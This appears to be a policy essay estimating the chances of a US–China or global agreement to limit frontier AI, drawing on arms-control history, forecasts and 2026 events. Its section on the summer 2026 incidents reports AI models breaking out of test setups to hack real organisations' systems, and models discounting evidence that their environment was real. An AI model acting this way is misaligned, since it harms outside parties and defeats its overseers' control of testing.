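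Gray's remark is too strong, because the United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other when they signed the INF Treaty. But Egel and Vaynman's reassurance about cheating doesn't apply well to AI takeover. The United States could safely spend years complaining about the Krasnoyarsk radar because the radar couldn't decide a war by itself, but nobody could safely respond that slowly to a secret superintelligence.

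### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Signing a treaty is only useful if governments then behave differently. In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first statistical review of whether treaties in general work. Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* explains that they searched 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies. About 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, and the final analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* (*Lessons for COP30* describes it as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that is roughly how many treaties exist.)

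Only trade and finance treaties had measurable success in a review that Poirier and Hoffman both worked on, which also covered treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems and the sea. They report that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design feature that seemed to help in those other fields. Transparency rules, oversight and complaint procedures made no measurable difference.

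Treaties negotiated by small groups of countries also seemed to do better, especially groups of fewer than about five. The effects were largest around signing, much smaller after ratification, and absent once treaties came into force. Hoffman and colleagues suspect that the attention and contact involved in negotiating matter more than the law itself.

This is weaker evidence against security treaties than it sounds. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers haven't studied some treaties enough. It is also hard to measure the success of a treaty meant to prevent a rare disaster. In the case of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, any nuclear war it had prevented would not appear in a dataset.

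The finding on enforcement is more useful and supports starting with a small group such as the United States and China. Enforcement still depends on someone noticing the violation, so the finding doesn't show that verification is pointless. Oversight also often means that a committee reads reports written by the governments it oversees, which is very different from inspectors who can have a data centre switched off.

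### Six cases

| Case | Dates | Parties | Verification | Known cheating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1922–1936 | US, Britain, Japan, France, Italy | None in the treaty; spies and news reports | Some Japanese and Italian cruisers above the weight limit | Slowed battleship building until Japan withdrew |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Signed 1972, in force since 1975 | Nearly 190 states | None | Huge secret Soviet programme | Still in force |
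| Montreal Protocol | Signed 1987, in force since 1989 | Every UN member | National reports and measurements of the air | Smuggling; illegal production in China in the 2010s | 98% of ozone-depleting substances phased out |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Signed 1993, in force since 1997 | 193 states | Declarations and inspections | Syrian chemical attacks; Russian nerve-agent poisonings | Members had destroyed their declared stockpiles by 2023 |
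| US–Russian nuclear treaties | 1972–2026 | US and Soviet Union, later Russia | Satellites, later inspections as well | Krasnoyarsk radar; a banned Russian cruise missile | New START, the last one, expired in February 2026 |
| Human cloning | UN declaration in 2005 | No binding worldwide treaty; many national bans | None worldwide | No confirmed birth of a cloned child | Restraint has held so far |

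Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, argue that such outcomes depend on whether states want the limit and whether it is practical. Whether states want it depends mostly on how useful the weapon is compared with how horrible it seems. A practical limit has clear rules, few essential parties and some way to see whether others comply. Scharre and Lamberth also find that an agreement's legal status makes little difference in itself, and matters much less than the fear of a rival responding in kind.

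Twelve entries in the paper's table of past attempts, covering 1868 to 1936, fit the pattern that agreements tend to hold when armies can easily do without the weapon. Six mostly held, including bans on exploding bullets and saw-backed bayonets. Four failed, including limits on submarines and on bombing undefended cities. The other two, on naval fleets and on bombs dropped from balloons, were short-lived. The clearest exception is poison gas. It was useful on the battlefield, but most armies avoided it in the Second World War because they feared retaliation.

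The Washington treaty worked for a while because it saved five governments money and because nobody could hide the ships it limited. It also pushed the powers to compete on other weapons as they spent less on battleships. A cap on AI training might similarly push companies towards better algorithms.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its own programme, much of it inside supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia didn't admit the real cause until 1992. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, but it ran for about 15 years before a senior scientist defected in 1989 and revealed it. Whistleblowers may be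 the best way to find a secret AI project, but they can take many years to come forward.

Chemical weapons were easier to give up because modern armies can protect their soldiers with masks and suits. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, but its enforcement is weak. Russia, for example, used its Security Council veto to shield Syria.

The Montreal Protocol comes closest to passing all four tests. Its trade ban gave countries a strong reason to join, and chemical companies could sell substitutes, so people could keep using refrigerators. Scientists could also detect violations without anyone's permission. When emissions of one banned gas rose in the 2010s, they traced much of the increase to eastern China by measuring the air, and emissions later fell. Air measurements could not detect a secret training run. Existing AI could partly substitute for more advanced AI, but not for someone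 who wants to do what only superintelligence could make possible.

The American and Russian treaties limited nuclear weapons without abolishing them, so neither side had to give up its ability to deter the other. Most of these treaties ended openly. The United States gave six months' notice before leaving two of them, in 2002 and 2019, and New START expired three years after Russia suspended its participation. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI treaty, which is shorter than most of the notice periods in a survey of 86 international agreements.

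Human cloning is a different kind of success, because hardly anyone powerful wanted to do it. Cloning would be dangerous for the child, and infertile couples have better options. Even so, governments failed to agree on a binding treaty. Almost all of them opposed cloning babies, but they disagreed about whether to ban cloning embryos for research as well. An AI treaty could fail over its scope in the same way, even if everyone agreed that nobody should build superintelligence yet.

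### A rough range for AI

One way to estimate how often such agreements succeed is to count the major attempts at arms control between rivals since 1920. An attempt counts as a success if it bound the main powers, let them detect serious violations and held for at least ten years. Seven of fourteen meet this standard: the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1972 limits on missile defences, the INF Treaty, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, the START series and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

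The seven failures are the proposed submarine ban of the 1920s, the interwar talks on armies and air forces, the Baruch Plan, the 1964 missile freeze, the Biological Weapons Convention, the talks on anti-satellite weapons and the 1996 ban on all nuclear tests, which has never come into force.

Only seven of these fourteen were bans that would have applied equally to the strongest states. Adding the Montreal Protocol and human cloning makes nine, of which three succeeded: the INF Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol.

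| What counts as success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any arms limit that met the standard | 7 of 14 | 50% |
| An equal ban that met the standard | 3 of 9 | 33% |
| An equal ban that also passed all four tests | 1 of 9 | 11% |

Circumstances made all three successful bans easier. Chemical companies had substitutes for the gases that damage the ozone layer, the superpowers kept other nuclear missiles, and chemical weapons had limited military value. If we exclude those three and cloning, none of the remaining five bans succeeded. Adding one success and one failure, a common adjustment for small samples, gives an estimated success rate of 1 in 7, or 14%. This reasoning is partly circular, though, because people tend to decide that a weapon wasn't very valuable after governments have given it up.

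The list also depends on judgment. Reclassifying two of the fourteen arms control cases could move the first rate as low as 36% or as high as 64%. More seriously, the list includes only attempts prominent enough to be remembered. Most arms races never led to serious talks, so these rates apply only if governments begin such talks.

Assuming a 30% chance of serious talks on a strong AI agreement, which is purely a guess, the overall chance of success would be about 3% to 15%. A prohibition fits the low end better because it would need to pass all four tests and what it would forbid has no good substitute. The best reason for a higher estimate is that a misaligned superintelligence would threaten whoever built it.

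Negotiators of an AI agreement may also have less time than their predecessors had. Talks on the INF Treaty began in 1980 and took seven years, with a break in the middle. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall about 2,000-fold in that time.

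## How likely a binding agreement is: forecasts and events, 2023 to 2026

Forecasts of an AI agreement between the United States and China range from 9% to 70%, mostly because the forecasting questions have different definitions of an agreement and different deadlines for reaching one.

### Forecasts of a US–China agreement

In spring 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus held a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind that year's call for a pause. About 20 experienced forecasters and AI specialists took part, with an average of five or six answering each question. Their median forecast was a 16% chance that the two countries would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring each to be open about its large training runs.

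Metaculus has since asked its users three related questions. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* covers any treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be signed* requires only the two countries' signatures. The newest is whether the US and China will agree to limit frontier development.

| What the US and China would do | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Probability |
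|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a treaty on openness about large training runs | Spring 2023 | 5 or 6 | 16% by 2030 |
| Be party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | October 2024 | Not listed | 20% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 37% by 2040 |
| The same | July 2025 | Not listed | 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 40% by 2040 |
| Sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | Late 2024 | Not listed | 35% by 2030, 58% by 2035, 70% by 2040 |
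| Agree to limit frontier AI development | June 2026 | 144 | 9% before 2029 |

These numbers don't form a trend. Signing a treaty is easier than becoming a party to it, because a country usually has to ratify a treaty before being bound by it. In the United States, ratification requires the approval of two thirds of the Senate. The United States signed the 1996 ban on nuclear tests but hasn't ratified it. If the same people had answered both questions in 2024, their forecasts would imply that only a little over half of signed treaties would bind both countries by the same date.

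Deadlines affect the forecasts just as much. Metaculus's 19% forecast from July 2025 works out at about 4.6% a year until 2030. At that rate, the chance of a treaty between June 2026 and the start of 2029 would be 11%, close to the 9% that Metaculus users gave the newest question. So the drop from 19% to 9% doesn't mean that forecasters became more pessimistic. The 2025 forecasts also imply a lower rate after 2030, about 3% a year, so forecasters apparently didn't expect a treaty to become easier to reach as AI improved.

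"Controls or monitors" is much easier to meet than the four tests of strong coordination. A treaty that made both governments announce their largest training runs would count, even if it had no inspectors or penalties and did not bind any other country. The newest question requires a limit, but its "agreement" need not be binding. A strong regime would satisfy all of these questions, so each forecast is best read as an upper limit on the chance of such a regime by the same date.

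The forecasters' record is mixed. Those at the 2023 workshop gave a 15% chance that reporting of large training runs would become compulsory by 2026. About six months later, President Biden ordered American companies to report runs above 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The forecasters were right to be sceptical about limits on training. They gave a 10% chance of American restrictions on training compute by 2025, and Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?* resolved to "no".

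### Other estimates

Experts think a government is much more likely to restrict a model on its own than to join a binding agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, when the United States, Britain or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. In the survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

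Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count as the kind of restriction the survey asked about, because Anthropic had already released both models. Some forecasters expected an early restriction because Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold a Mythos model suggested dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others thought such voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary.

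A government that can block a release has some of the legal powers a treaty would need, but its orders don't bind other countries.

Few individuals have published probability estimates. Kokotajlo's team gives its US–China deal a 5–20% chance, which is optimistic next to the Metaculus forecasts because the deal would be much stricter than a treaty that only monitors AI. Dodge and Hochberg's estimate is "essentially zero". Neither estimate is neutral, since both come from people arguing for a policy.

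A rough estimate of the chance of a strong regime can start from the 30% chance of a treaty by 2035. If a quarter of the treaties that would count toward that 30% passed all four tests, which is a guess, the chance of a strong regime would be 7.5%. That is within the 3–15% range suggested by the history of arms control. About 5–10% by 2035 therefore seems reasonable, with only a few percent before 2029.

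### Nine events against the four tests

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter collected more than 25,000 signatures within five weeks, but no leading company paused. That November, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England which recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration didn't require anyone to act. The 2025 superintelligence statement called for a prohibition, but its signatories had no power to impose one.

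The United States and China did little together on AI until 2026. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Geneva to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. The talks drifted into politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander think the turning point came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software and that the company wouldn't release the model publicly. At their Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI.

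At a second summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the agreement but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

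The White House signed an accord with AI companies in September. Under it, six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters. In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

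Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

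The other two events were warnings. *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay saying that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year.

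| Event | Binding duties | Covers every capable actor | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | No | No | No | No |
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | No | Nearly | No | No |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | No | The two main ones | No | No |
| White House accord, 2026 | No, voluntary | Six American companies | Auditors the companies hire | No |
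| Paris Call, 2026 | No | No | Some outside testing | No |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | No | The two main ones | No | No |
| *Qiushi* essay, 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| UN Secretary-General's call, 2026 | Not yet | Addressed to all countries | Proposes independent oversight | No |

None of the nine creates a binding duty or a way to punish violators. The letter and the 2025 statement called for limits on how capable AI may become, but governments and companies have not agreed to any such limit.

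There has been some progress, though. In 2024, Biden and Xi agreed only that humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and even this followed months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks (Nover, 2024, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*). The Shenzhen understanding extends the principle to all major military operations. But MacCarthy and Schonander observe that in 2024 each country wanted humans in control of its own weapons regardless of the other's policy, so the two governments only had to negotiate when and where to announce it. Giving up better AI would be a sacrifice, and the Shenzhen understanding gives little indication of whether either country would make it.

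### What the two governments want

On 8 September, Bessent told an audience, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes that his argument depends on China refusing to cooperate, so an offer from China might change the American position or might show that China was never the real reason for it.

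Trump's statements favour the second reading. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve the American lead. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed anything that would "control and stifle" AI, but that AI's bad elements needed careful management.

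Xi sounds more open to cooperation than Trump. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control. That isn't an offer to limit AI, and in Shenzhen he also urged its wider use.

Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published what many observers took to be China's conditions. The United States would have to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition, and first show that its rules work against its own companies.

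The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition. It points to investigations of OpenAI by state attorneys general and to an Illinois law that will require independent audits of frontier models from 2028. This assessment is generous, because CCTV asked for published rules as well as outside audits, and the federal government has kept its framework for reviewing new models secret.

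The first condition could be an even bigger problem. Both governments could agree to restrict a hacking tool for criminals because it is clearly a security threat. But a cap on frontier training would restrain competition as well as the threat, because the same general-purpose model creates both. China could reasonably see the cap as a way to lock in the American lead.

Specialists disagree about how much the talks should attempt. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to exchange testing methods and don't think the two countries should aim for a treaty, or even shared norms. They quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that limit China's development and put modest limits on American AI. MacCarthy and Schonander's plan is more realistic for 2026, and knowing each other's tests could help later negotiators. But building trust takes years,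 and a compute cap is harder to enforce the later it starts.

### Three obstacles to a ban

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne identify three reasons humanity might fail to ban dangerous AI. The first is that people don't agree AI is an existential threat. They quote a 2024 interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was no emergency yet, just "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in".

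This obstacle has shrunk. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and asking the US government to support international efforts to "pace the frontier". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. The 2023 workshop had estimated a 50% chance that three of the largest labs would jointly commit to constraining development or deployment before 2027. The endorsements are weaker than such a commitment because the letter doesn't define how the pacing would be done.

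The second obstacle is temptation, which is growing as AI becomes more profitable and people come to depend on it. The third is the race between developers. Bessent's remark about pausing is an example, because its reasoning would keep the United States from pausing first even if he thought the danger was severe.

### Reflection and persuasion

Cappelen and colleagues also describe three ways a ban could still come about. In the first, people think carefully about AI and conclude that it is too dangerous to build. They compare this to the abolition of slavery. In a more selfish version, leaders ban powerful AI because it threatens their own position.

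Self-interest seems a more promising basis for an agreement, especially in China. The Center for American Progress argues that an AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and that the party probably worries more about a reckless American company than a Chinese one. Shortly before the May summit, the official *People's Daily* described AI safety as a challenge China shares with the United States, according to AI Safety in China's *China, US launch AI dialogue*.

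American leaders have similar reasons to worry, but they also face voters, investors and companies that want faster progress. Reflection is also slow. Abolishing slavery took generations, and automated AI research might not leave that much time.

The second path is persuasion by AI itself. Cappelen and colleagues cite the legal scholar Peter Salib, who argues that AI systems may not want to improve themselves. If so, a future AI might convince humanity to stop improving AI.

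Relying on AI to talk rival governments into a treaty would be risky. An AI able to do that might already be powerful enough to be dangerous, and officials would have good reason to suspect it of manipulating them. Each government would probably also consult its own AI, built by companies that want to keep developing AI. It is more plausible that AI could help negotiators design inspections that both sides can accept.

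### The 2026 incidents as a test of the accident path

The third path is an accident, or perhaps only a near miss, that frightens governments into acting. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents could help with two of the obstacles by convincing people of the danger and suggesting an obvious limit to set. For example, if an AI caused a disaster by copying itself onto other computers, governments might agree to ban that ability.

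They expect an accident to be more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, AI clearly caused it, and developers couldn't easily have prevented it by adjusting the system. But large accidents are rarer, so the ones most likely to lead to a ban may never happen.

The incidents of summer 2026 were a small test of this idea. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' systems. One target of OpenAI's models was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

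| What makes a ban more likely | The 2026 incidents |
|---|---|
| Large accident | No. The intrusions did little lasting damage |
| Clearly caused by AI | Mostly. The models carried out the attacks themselves, though their testers had made mistakes |
| Hard to prevent by adjusting the system | No. Better isolation would have prevented at least some of them |

Anthropic reported that testers had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. People can easily explain such an accident away as a badly set up test. But Anthropic also found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, which is more worrying and harder to fix. Four companies had similar incidents, which also makes simple carelessness a less convincing explanation.

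According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic responded by briefly pausing training on their new models, and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. Anthropic said that a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development would benefit the world, but it didn't slow down alone.

The White House met AI companies on 4 August to discuss government reviews of new models. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) links the meeting to models that had seemingly gone rogue. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes it as an attempt to end confusion about regulation. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that taking part is voluntary and that only selected companies will see the details.

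The incidents did little to bring about this framework, because Trump ordered it on 2 June, before the companies disclosed them. The US–China dialogue also began before the disclosures. The incidents are more likely to have led to the incident channel, which the two governments agreed on in September, two months after the first disclosures. Internationally, then, the incidents seem to have produced at most a way for two governments to warn each other.

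Accidents can also make a race worse. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said American labs needed to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Earlier that week, the US government had tightened restrictions on China's access to chips. When an AI disaster involves a foreign model or a criminal, governments may respond with export controls and better weapons instead of limits on themselves.

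Older disasters give mixed evidence. Cappelen and colleagues cite the Hindenburg, which ended the age of airships, and Three Mile Island. They say nobody was injured at Three Mile Island, yet the United States never again built a nuclear plant from scratch. (Two new reactors did open at an existing plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024.) They also note that cars kill over a million people a year and keep getting bigger. Aeroplanes could replace airships, and coal and gas could replace nuclear power, but frontier AI has no obvious substitute.

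Covid is a better guide to international action. It killed millions of people, yet countries took until 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and did so without the United States.

A bigger AI accident could still matter a lot. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts also gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035, which implies a chance of about 31% by that year. Participants in the 2023 workshop expected a moderate AI catastrophe to raise the chance of American compute restrictions from 10% to 30%.

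If a serious accident had a 20% chance of happening before 2029 and would triple the chance of a US–China agreement, the 9% forecast would imply about a 6% chance of agreement without an accident and 19% with one. Even after an accident, the two countries would probably fail to agree in time. They would have a better chance if they had already settled what to limit and how to check it, but they haven't yet discussed either in their dialogue.
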